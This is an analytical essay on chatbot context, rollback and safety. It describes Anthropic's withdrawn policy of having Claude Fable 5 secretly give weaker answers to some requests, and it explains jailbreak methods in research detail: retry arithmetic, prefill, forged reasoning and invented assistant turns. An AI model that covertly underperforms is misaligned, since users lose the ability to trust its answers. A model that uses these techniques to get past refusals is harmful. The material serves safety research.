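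Companies can also introduce faults themselves. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, two of which altered the context.

On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept editing files and running commands with less and less record of why. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing, and Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10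 April.

Users noticed the symptoms, and Anthropic says their reports allowed it to find and fix the problems. But users could not see the cause in the conversation on their screens, because the missing text was reasoning. They could have seen it in a display of what the software sent. Even a count of reasoning blocks would have dropped suddenly after the idle hour.

The other change was a line Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April to make Claude less wordy. The line limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and set a stricter limit on text between tool calls. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop in performance with this line, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. Publishing the line would probably not have helped a user find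 the fault, since a request for short answers looks harmless. It might have helped outside developers, who could have tested Claude with and without it.

Anthropic deliberately hid a change from users when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original version of the model's system card, a 319-page report on safety testing. The quoted passage describes safeguards against people using Fable to develop competing frontier models. When a request triggered them, Fable would still answer, but less effectively, and the user would not know. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. For biology and cybersecurity, by contrast, users would see that a less capable model had taken over.

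The passage lists three possible methods, and showing users the full context would have exposed only "prompt modification", which changes the text that the model receives. "Steering vectors" adjust the model's internal calculations as it runs, and "parameter-efficient fine-tuning" trains a small change into the model itself. A user could read all of an unaltered context and still get a deliberately weakened answer. They would need a notice that a safeguard had acted to know about it.

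Researchers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling it "secret sabotage". The percentage was small, but anyone who got a poor answer about AI engineering now had reason to wonder whether Anthropic had weakened it.

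Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within two days. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says that flagged requests in its apps now go to an Opus model, and that users receive a notice of which model handled them. Developers using the programming interface get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen another model to take over.

The Fable case is good evidence for disclosure, but not for the idea that users will catch hidden influence by themselves. People learned about the safeguards because Anthropic had described them in a passage among hundreds of pages, and a few readers found it and alerted everyone else. Public documents may often inform people this way, through a small number of experts who read them.

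### Do people use the controls they have?

For *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded every control they could find for seeing, editing, deleting or sharing data in six chatbot services: Character.ai, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Pi. They checked each service as a signed-out visitor, a free user and a paying user between November 2024 and January 2025. The controls differed considerably. Some services let people manage data by typing a request in the chat, which is flexible but can leave it unclear what the request will do. Meta AI and Pi had no memory features to control.

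This was an expert review that included no ordinary users, and companies have changed their products since. It shows what a patient specialist could find in the menus, which is probably close to the most anyone would find. Earlier research that Li, Wu and colleagues cite is less encouraging. For example, Habib and colleagues found that people struggled to locate privacy settings on conventional websites and to understand the choices there.

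Dash and colleagues studied 80 regular ChatGPT users with at least 100 conversations each. Only 25 had ever explicitly asked ChatGPT to update its memory. But people may have opened the memory page without typing a request, which the chat records would not show.

The Claude Code complaints offer rougher evidence. Their third cause was that Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March. It told users about this in the product and later added notices at startup and a visible selector, but most people stayed on the lower setting. Some no doubt preferred the faster replies. Still, enough users complained that Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April, which solved the problem that a visible setting had not.

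Poor understanding may be as big an obstacle as inattention. Research cited in *What should AI forget?* (2026) suggests that people often have an incomplete idea of what AI systems remember, when the systems recall it and how it affects their replies. The work also describes how users who find an unwanted memory have to correct the stored memories one at a time, while the system may be adding more.

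### What could go wrong with showing more?

Published instructions may help attackers look for loopholes. Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding the Fable safeguards, in a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Hidden safeguards could cover a narrower range of requests and interrupt fewer innocent users. After the reversal, the company told Goldman to expect more false positives while it refined the system, so part of the burden of openness fell on people doing legitimate work.

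I find this worry more convincing for detection systems than for system prompts. The right request can often get a model to reveal hidden text in its context. Willison, for example, published one that made ChatGPT print its hidden summary of the user's past chats. A system prompt that protects people only while it stays secret is therefore weak protection. A company can also publish the instructions that shape ordinary answers while keeping the details of its detection software private. Fable's current notices are a similar compromise, since users learn that a safeguard acted but not exactly what triggered it.

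Another worry is that nobody will read the whole context. The conversations that Wang and colleagues compacted ran to about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Showing all of that before every reply would be useless to most people and could make the one important line harder to find.

A good display would instead show what changed since the last turn, including anything the software removed. It could also list the user's standing constraints separately. Wang and colleagues built such a list for the model. Their software extracts the constraints before compaction and attaches them to the summary afterwards, and more than 90% of them survived in each of three test settings. The same list could appear beside the chat, where Yue would have had one short line to check. The researchers did not test showing the list to people.

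Companies also hide reasoning to stop competitors from using it to train their own models. But users can get much of the benefit of transparency without being able to read the reasoning. To detect the Claude Code bug, a user would only have needed to know that earlier reasoning had disappeared, which a company could report without revealing the reasoning itself.

The objection I take most seriously is that a partial display could be worse than none. *What should AI forget?* cites a study in which people rated a chatbot with memory more highly when they could see the memory than when they couldn't. If visibility raises trust whether or not the display is complete, users may stop looking for the faults it leaves out. A person might check ChatGPT's list of sources, find nothing odd, and conclude that no old memory had affected the answer. OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete, but the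 warning is on a help page they may never have read.

An incomplete list can still show users some of what is in the context, including a planted memory, but it can't show that nothing else is there. That is a reason to keep the list and put the warning next to it.

### Seeing a fault and being able to change it

A chatbot can be good at describing what it has stored but very bad at changing it. Goel and colleagues asked agents to delete or correct specific facts, then checked whether the requests had worked.

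| Memory system | Score for describing its contents | Deletion requests that worked | Edit requests that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history kept in the context | 84% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Mem0 | 81% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Letta | 66% | 19% | 3.7% |
| HippoRAG | 82% | 0% | 3.7% |
| MilaMem, the researchers' prototype | 83% | 47% | 3.1% |

The system that scored highest for describing its contents did not delete anything. A request to forget something, like any follow-up correction, leaves the original message in the system's context. The tests covered only requests made in conversation, through the researchers' own connection to each system. A delete button, which Goel and colleagues recommend, might work better.

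The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but leaves the source in place. OpenAI tells users who want to fully remove a saved memory to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any other files or connected apps that contain it. A user who sees an incorrect memory and presses the most obvious button may therefore mistakenly believe it is gone.

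But people can often act on what they see even if they can't edit it. When the simulated user in the inbox experiment restated the lost constraint in the first message after compaction, which any user could do, the share of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30% to 13%. That rate is still far from safe for an agent with access to somebody's email, and the user would do better to withdraw the agent's permission to delete.

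Fable's notices are also useful to people who can't switch the safeguard off. A researcher who sees that a weaker model has answered can discount the answer, reword an innocent request or take the work elsewhere. Similarly, the researcher could benefit from reading the whole context without being able to edit it, so permission to rewrite the model's earlier replies would need a separate justification.

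## Do rollback and retrying make conversations safer?

Users who can't rewrite a reply can still remove it by rolling back or regenerating, which often helps when the reply is wrong. But they can remove a refusal or warning just as easily, then ask again until the model answers differently.

### Why a wrong answer keeps causing trouble

The context pollution that Barry and Hines described can come from the model's own mistakes, such as an invented fact that later replies build on.

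Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, measured how often this happens. They took 150 real chatbot conversations and had GPT-5.2 write new replies at 729 points in them. Another model judged that 14.3% of the new replies carried over a fault from an earlier one. In one example, a user got code for one method of analysing data and then asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. With the earlier reply removed, it wrote correct code.

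When the researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 faults in the three most common categories disappeared. A few might have disappeared in any rerun, since replies vary, but the result suggests that the content of the earlier replies caused the faults, rather than the length of the conversation.

### Instructions that arrive a piece at a time

The best-known evidence that chats go wrong is in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took test questions that models usually answer well and split each into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several messages. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the melting may come up only in the fifth message, after the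 model has already worked out an answer.

Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did little harm. The models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then rely on those guesses.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times so they could separate ability from luck. The models' better runs were only 16% worse than with the full question, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. This supports retrying, because a model that has just failed may well succeed on another attempt, although the user still has to be able to tell which attempt succeeded.

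Newer models have the same problem, though often to a lesser degree. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five models, and all five did worse when the instructions came in pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and by 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model. However, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested systems that look up documents before answering, found at least one model that kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

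### Does going back repair the conversation?

Two conditions in the study by Laban and colleagues come close to testing a fresh start, although users could not roll back the conversation. In one, the model received all the pieces of the request in a single opening message. In the other, it received them over several turns, and the user then restated them all in a final message. The final request was the same in both, so the conditions differed mainly in whether a conversation came before it.

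| Model | All pieces in one opening message | Pieces spread over several turns | Spread over several turns, then restated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |

Restating everything recovered about half of the loss. The rest, 14 points for GPT-4o and 18 for GPT-4o-mini, seems to come from leaving the failed attempts in the context. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate what they have told it, then start a new chat with the result. This is good advice if the user checks the consolidated version, since a model can drop an instruction when consolidating, just as it can in compaction.

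Keeping old versions is useful in programming for a similar reason. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models revised code over eight turns as the requirements changed. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. A developer who notices the loss will probably do better to return to the working version than to keep asking for repairs.

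Deciding how much to remove is harder. Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%), but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). The average score across all tasks rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Replacing the replies helped a lot when the model had to call software functions and hurt when it had to write code, perhaps because later requests for code often build on earlier code.

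They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. But more than half of the replacements made no difference, and how recent a reply was barely predicted whether removing it would help. A user who can tell that a chat has gone wrong may therefore have little idea how far back to go. Some of the improvement was luck. When the researchers reran 60 of the most influential replacements, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

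Huang and colleagues found that answers got much worse when the model received only the latest message, as it would if the user started over. Keeping the user's messages and cutting each earlier reply to a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping everything. So the evidence favours removing the part that went wrong, and starting over makes sense mainly when the user can restate what matters.

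### Long conversations with people in distress

Weakened safeguards are a greater safety concern than wrong answers about snowballs. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

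*DelusionEval* (2026) measured how the amount of conversation history affects models' replies, using 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. According to Stanford's description of the method, each model receives the real transcript up to a chosen message and writes the next reply, so researchers can test the same message with more or less history before it. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time with another 350 messages of history.

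This is close to a comparison between continuing a conversation and starting afresh, and the result favours starting afresh. But the history contained the original chatbot's replies, which were more delusional and more flattering than those of any model in the test. The models may have been imitating replies that they would not have written themselves.

Other studies suggest that conversation history can also protect people. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT in which another model played a troubled or conspiracy-minded user. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn, then less and less. GPT-5 suggested it about as often overall, but more often as the conversation went on. Returning to an early turn would probably have made GPT-4o more protective and GPT-5 less so. The pattern is only suggestive,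 because the study had just 14 conversations for each version.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month in which a stressed, isolated man gradually develops psychosis. The three Claude 4.5 models began to describe his experiences as a possible mental health problem within six messages. Claude Opus 4.1 did not do so until message 21, when its responses changed abruptly. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never described his experiences that way.

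For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a fresh start would have removed a month of replies that went along with the delusion, but for Opus 4.1, a new chat at message 22 would have removed the evidence that had finally changed its response. The man might well have preferred the earlier, more agreeable replies, and rollback would have let him return to that point in the conversation.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) also found differences between models when it compared their replies to a delusional user at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. Newer safeguards may depend more on conversation history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to detect subtle signs of risk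 that emerge over time. A model can't use those signs if they are in a chat it no longer receives, and in 2025 OpenAI was already looking for ways to carry protection from one chat to the next.

The benefit of rollback may also be brief. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far the internal activity of three open-weight models strayed from their usual assistant character. The models stayed close to it when helping with code, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious. They were more likely to give harmful answers when they were further from that character. A model's distance from it depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on its distance the turn before. If that holds in other models, a user who rolls back and then sends similar messages will soon produce the same drift.

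### Removing a refusal or a warning

The tendency that makes errors persist should also help refusals persist. If a model declines a request and the user argues, the model receives its own refusal along with the argument, and it can consider that the user has already asked for something harmful. After a rollback, it receives only the harmless opening turns and the reworded request.

This also affects ordinary users who aren't attacking the chatbot. Suppose the cook asks whether soup left on the counter overnight is safe to eat, and the chatbot says to throw it away. The cook presses the retry button a few times, and eventually one reply wrongly says that a good boil will make the soup safe. The cook has kept asking until they got the answer they wanted, and the warnings are no longer in the conversation.

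Branching would at least leave the old warning where the cook could find it, though the model on the new branch wouldn't receive it either.

### How small chances add up

Retrying turns a small chance of a harmful answer into a much larger one. Let p be the chance that a single try produces a harmful answer. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, the chance that none of n tries produces a harmful answer is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So:

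P(at least one harmful answer) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 50 times has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one answer. A refusal rate that would sound safe to most people can therefore fail to stop a user who keeps retrying.

| Number of independent tries | Chance of at least one harmful answer when p = 2% |
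|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

Real tries are not independent in this way. A test result of 2% is usually an average over many requests, some of which are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer. Suppose a tenth of requests get a harmful answer 20% of the time and the rest never do. The average is still 2%, but 50 tries at a randomly chosen request now produce a harmful answer only about 10% of the time, because retrying almost always works on that tenth of requests and never works on the rest. An average can't distinguish this case from the one in the table, so a useful safety test has to repeat each request many times and report the results for each one separately.

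People also learn from refusals. Regeneration sends the same context again, so p stays roughly the same, but someone who rewords the request after each failure may raise p, in which case the formula gives too low a figure. However, the person also has to recognise a harmful answer that would actually work, and someone who needs a chatbot's help may not be able to.

Providers can change the result by counting attempts across an account instead of treating each conversation as new. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that after a serious violation the company may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

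Suppose that each refused try carries a chance d of getting the user banned. Every try then ends in a harmful answer, with probability p, or in a ban, with probability (1 − p)d, or in another try. Since the third outcome only postpones the other two, the chance that the user gets a harmful answer before being banned is:

P(harmful answer before a ban) = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 2% and an invented d of 10%, this comes to about 17%, even if the user never stops retrying. Without a ban, the chance would climb towards 100%. A second account would raise the chance from 17% to 31%, which explains why OpenAI also looks for a banned user's other accounts.

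Under such limits, an innocent person who ran into five mistaken refusals would have a 41% chance of losing their account, at the same 10%. A provider therefore has to look at what people are asking for, not just count refusals. It also has to keep a record of tries that users have rolled back. This is technically easy for a company that runs the model, because a turn removed from the context can stay in the company's logs, but nobody can do it for an open-weight model on a private computer.

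### What happens when Claude ends a chat

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. According to *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), they may do so as a last resort, when a user keeps making harmful or abusive requests despite attempts to redirect them, or when a user asks for the chat to end. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly in case the models have welfare that such conversations could harm, though it also mentioned safety.

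Users can't send more messages in an ended conversation, but they can immediately start a new chat or edit and retry an earlier message to open a new branch of the old one. Anthropic allowed this editing so that people wouldn't lose important long conversations. In May 2026, Artificial Ideas found that editing a message in Claude's app opened a branch, and Anthropic's announcement still described the feature this way in June. The announcement names only Opus 4 and 4.1, so it doesn't establish what newer Claude models do.

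The feature is therefore a weak barrier to misuse. It ends only one branch of a conversation, and the user can return to any point before the abuse began, where the context contains no sign of it. The interruption may be enough to stop someone who is merely angry. Stopping a determined person would require a limit on the account, but Anthropic says that ending one conversation doesn't affect the user's others.

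Branching may sometimes be safer. In the test by Sterna and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation at message 30, after urging the simulated man in nine replies to step away from the chatbot. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat with anyone who might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, but a model can misjudge that risk. A real person in his position could have edited the last message and continued with a model that still had the whole history. He could also have gone back to message 15, before Opus 4.1 had raised any concern about his mental health.

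### Undoing the text but not the action

Another weakness of rollback is that it can remove an agent's actions from the context without undoing their effects, such as sent messages or changed files. Suppose the cook asks an agent to invite six guests to dinner on Friday, and it sends the emails. The cook then remembers that dinner is on Saturday, rolls the conversation back and asks again with the right day. The guests still have the Friday invitations, but the agent's context no longer shows that they were sent.

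Some tools can reverse part of what an agent has done, though none can take back an email that someone has read. EvoGraph, for instance, restores the code along with the chat. The checkpoints designed by Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari store only messages, so restoring one changes nothing outside the conversation.

Rolling back can even make things worse, because it may remove the agent's only record of what it did. An agent that no longer has the first invitation in its context will send the second without mentioning the first, and the guests will have two dates with no explanation. An agent that has deleted a file may keep working as though the file still exists. When the Claude Code bug removed Claude's earlier reasoning, for example, Claude began to forget things and repeat itself.

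Software could reduce this risk by showing the user, before a rollback, which actions it can reverse and which it can't. Afterwards, it could add a short note to the restored context listing the actions still in effect. The cook's agent could then write to the guests to correct the date, which it can't do if its context has no record of the first email.

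## Why does changing the model's words weaken its refusals, and how often?

Rollback removes a refusal after the model has written it. Someone who can write the model's words can instead prevent the refusal, either by supplying the start of the reply (prefill) or by inventing an earlier turn in which the model agrees to help. Both methods can serve as jailbreaks, which are manipulations that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

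Researchers have measured prefill far more often than invented turns. They report success rates from under 1% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from how they count successes.

### How a few words steer the rest of a reply

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it calculates how likely every possible token is to come next, given the request and the part of the reply that already exists:

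P(next token | request, reply so far)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the reply and repeats the calculation. The formula does not include who wrote the reply so far, so words a person supplied affect the next choice just as the model's own would.

Suppose a company has told the cook's chatbot to discuss only cooking, and the cook asks it for a four-letter Spanish river for a crossword. The probabilities in the table are invented.

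| Reply so far | Next token | Chance that the finished reply names the river |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Sorry" 98%, "The" 2% | 2.9% |
| "Sorry" | A comma 95%, anything else 5% | 1% |
| "The" | "answer" 90%, anything else 10% | 95% |

The figure of 2.9% follows from the other two rows. The model can reach the river after "Sorry", which is a common opening but rarely leads there, or after "The", which is a rare opening but usually does:

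(0.98 × 0.01) + (0.02 × 0.95) = 0.0288

If the cook supplies "The" as a prefill, the chance that the model answers with the river rises from 2.9% to 95%. The question and the model's parameters are the same, but the prefill skips the model's choice of first word, which was the only choice that upheld the company's rule.

The cook can get the same result by luck through regeneration, but that takes about 35 tries on average, while prefill usually takes one. To stop both, a developer would have to change the last row, so that the model could still decline after starting with "The".

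### Safety training that fades after the opening

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that developers had mostly not done this. It compared the chat versions of two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with their base versions, which had learned to continue text but had no safety training.

The chat models' refusals nearly all began the same way. On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. The researchers then supplied the start of a refusal to the base models. Harmful answers fell from 68.6% of requests for base Llama 2 and 85.4% for base Gemma to between 1% and 16%, depending on the model and the phrase. Prefill can therefore make a model safer too. More importantly, a model can look safe after learning little more than how to begin an apology, because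 a refusal naturally follows.

Qi and colleagues tested how deep safety training went by giving the base and safety-trained versions of each model the same request and the same part of a harmful answer, then comparing their probabilities for the next token. The two versions differed a lot over the first few tokens but much less after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have. As the researchers supplied more of the opening, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. They called this problem "shallow safety alignment".

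Their explanation is that training doesn't give models practice at recovering from a bad opening, which is what prefill requires. People who write example replies don't naturally write half of a dangerous answer and then refuse to finish it. Developers also have models write their own replies and reward the good ones, but a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening to recover from.

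Llama 2 and Gemma are now old, but the weakness persists in newer models. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) used prefill as a harder test because its trained models already did so well on ordinary safety tests. Training can keep a model cautious further into its reply, as *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports for three models, but developers have to train for this deliberately.

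### Does the model fail to notice the harm?

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that prefill can get small open-weight models to answer dangerous requests without making those requests look harmless to the model. Kwon trained a simple classifier to read a model's internal activity at the end of a request and score how harmful the request appeared, from 0 to 1. Prefill cut one model's refusals from 100% to 3%, but the requests it now answered scored 0.975 on average, about the same as the requests it had refused without a prefill.

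Part of this result was inevitable, because these models process text in order and a prefill can't change what the model has already computed about the request. It was still unclear why a model that detects the harm doesn't refuse.

To investigate, Kwon added the internal signal for harm back into different parts of the reply. Adding it throughout the first half brought refusals back to 42%, as much as adding it throughout the whole reply. Adding it to the second half, even at double strength, brought them back to only 6%. So the early part of the reply, not just the first token, determines whether the model refuses.

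Another experiment used a base model, which has no safety training for a prefill to overcome. When Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the prefill, the share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left the share at 64%. The prefill's effect therefore seems to come mostly from the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, as in the crossword example, with a smaller part specific to safety training.

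Kwon did most of this work on models with under 4 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Two larger models, with 7 and 14 billion, still refused 24% and 15% of the time with a prefill. But the point about order holds at any size, so a filter that reads only the user's request works equally well with or without a prefill. Such a filter can still be poor, as Kwon's own classifier gave much lower scores to harmful requests whose wording differed from its training examples.

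### Why an invented earlier turn works differently

After an invented turn, the model still writes its reply from the first word, so it can open with a refusal. The invented turn changes the record of how the model has behaved so far.

Models tend to repeat their earlier behavior. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models long series of requests and recorded which requests they refused. On one set of requests, the models refused 90% of the time right after a refusal, but only 33% of the time right after any other reply.

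The researchers measured this persistence by adding the probability that a refusal follows a refusal to the probability that a non-refusal follows a non-refusal. If earlier responses made no difference, the sum would be 1. For refusals, it was 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. For factual errors it was only about 1.12, so refusing was much more persistent than getting facts wrong. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed broadly similar patterns.

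Some of this may reflect the requests themselves rather than habit. Simhi and colleagues put similar requests next to each other, so a model might refuse two in a row simply because both warranted refusal. The effect weakened when they shuffled the topics, which fits either explanation. The models also wrote all these turns themselves, whereas an invented turn has to pass as the model's own.

Edited text may easily pass as the model's own, because models are bad at keeping track of who wrote what. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers to detect how a model internally represents the source of a text. They put identical passages from ordinary web pages under different labels, such as user, assistant or tool. Because only the label varied, the classifiers could learn only how the label changed the model's internal representations.

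The researchers then tested the classifiers on a conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average score of 85%. The score was 83% when the researchers removed every label, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's. The model relied on how the text sounded, and the label hardly mattered. In four models, text written in the style of a user still registered mainly as the user's when it was labelled as a tool result.

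Ye and colleagues call this role confusion and showed that it can defeat refusals. They added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests and sent them to six OpenAI models as ordinary user messages. Standard jailbreaks had worked on at most 4% of requests, but the forgeries worked on 17% to 52% for three GPT-5 models and over 80% for the other three. Absurd reasons worked almost as well as plausible ones, so the quality of the argument doesn't seem to have mattered much. When the researchers kept the content of the forgeries but changed the style, the average success rate dropped from 61% to 10%.

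This complicates the idea that a false turn gets its power from the assistant label. A user who can only type in a chat box can gain some of the same authority by writing in the right style, so locking the model's earlier turns blocks only one method of attack. Still, a false assistant turn can have both the right style and the right label, so the model has very little evidence that the turn is false. This last point is an inference, because Ye and colleagues tested imitations of reasoning and of user messages but did not edit any assistant turns.

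### Microsoft's test of edited histories

In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem (2025) tested invented assistant turns by sending models a conversation in which the model appeared to have already begun cooperating on a forbidden subject. They tried each of 11 tasks up to five times and counted a task as a success if any try worked. They checked every output by hand.

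Nearly all the models complied, and most tasks succeeded on the first try. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2 Flash completed all 11 tasks, GPT-4.5 completed nine, and OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, completed six. The researchers noticed that after a model complied on one subject, it became more likely to discuss related ones, but they did not quantify this.

The scores exaggerate the danger somewhat. The tasks ranged from weapons to a profane rant about inflation and a story containing a fight, and some models might have written the rant or the story anyway. Russinovich and Salem did not report how the models responded to the same requests without the invented turn, so it is unclear how many of the successes were due to it. Five tries at 11 tasks is also a small sample.

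Llama 2 was the exception, resisting all 11 tasks in both sizes that Russinovich and Salem tested. Yet Qi and colleagues had found that a long enough prefill usually produced a harmful answer from models in the same family. A model can apparently resist made-up earlier turns when it writes its whole reply itself, even if it can't recover once the opening of that reply has been written for it. Resistance to one attack is therefore weak evidence about resistance to the other.

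Newer models may have become harder to mislead in this way. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models a record in which they seemed to have already misbehaved. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. A model's release date predicted this rate better than its size did.

Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, a shorter account for the public, also reports that ChatGPT and Copilot were not susceptible because their providers keep the conversation history on their own servers. The attack requires either an open-weight model or a conversation history stored on the client.

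### How often does prefill work on open-weight models?

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), of the non-profit institute FAR.AI, ran the largest test so far in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tried 23 prefill strategies, each in five versions, on 50 models from six developers, which makes 115 tries per request. The 179 requests were unmistakably harmful and mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

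Two other AI models judged the replies without seeing the prefills. One scored how much a reply would help someone cause harm, and the other classified it as harmful or not. A reply counted only if the first judge rated it as strong, actionable help and the second classified it as harmful. As a baseline, the researchers also sent each request 115 times with no prefill, to separate the effect of prefilling from that of retrying.

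They reported two attack success rates. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests on which the single most successful strategy worked, in at least one of its five versions. The any-strategy rate is the share of requests on which at least one of the 23 strategies worked. Suppose there are three requests and two strategies. One strategy works on the first and second requests, and the other works on the second and third. The best-strategy rate is two out of three, and the any-strategy rate is three out of three. The any-strategy rate is never lower than the best-strategy rate, because it includes every request on which the best strategy worked.

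| Model | No prefill, 5 tries | No prefill, 115 tries | Best strategy, 5 tries | Any strategy, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 update) | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
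| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

For five of these six large models, the best strategy worked on between 74% and 96% of requests. A real person wouldn't know in advance which strategy was best for a given model, so these are the success rates for someone well informed or lucky. But someone who tried every strategy in the collection would have succeeded even more often.

Prefill can get past refusals that retrying can't. Within five tries, Kimi-K2-Thinking gave a harmful answer to 7.8% of plain requests. If tries were independent, 115 of them should have raised this to about 85%, but it reached only 8.9%. The model refused most requests every time, but prefill got past nearly all of those refusals.

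Larger models were generally no safer against prefill. Without prefill, the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 93% of requests over 115 tries, and the version with 405 billion to 67%. With prefill, the rates were 98% and 97%. In one family of Qwen reasoning models, the largest was the most vulnerable, at 84% compared with 70% for the smallest.

Reasoning offered some protection. GPT-OSS-120B's any-strategy rate was 25% when it could reason before answering, compared with 100% when the researchers made it skip that stage. But with a prefill designed for that model, the rate was 92.2%, and the model's replies were longer and more detailed.

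### What counts as a success

Most of the reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, typically produced the harmful material in their reasoning and often then refused in their final answer, so users of an app that hides the reasoning would have seen only the refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because, when they inspected them by hand, the harmful material was typically well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code.

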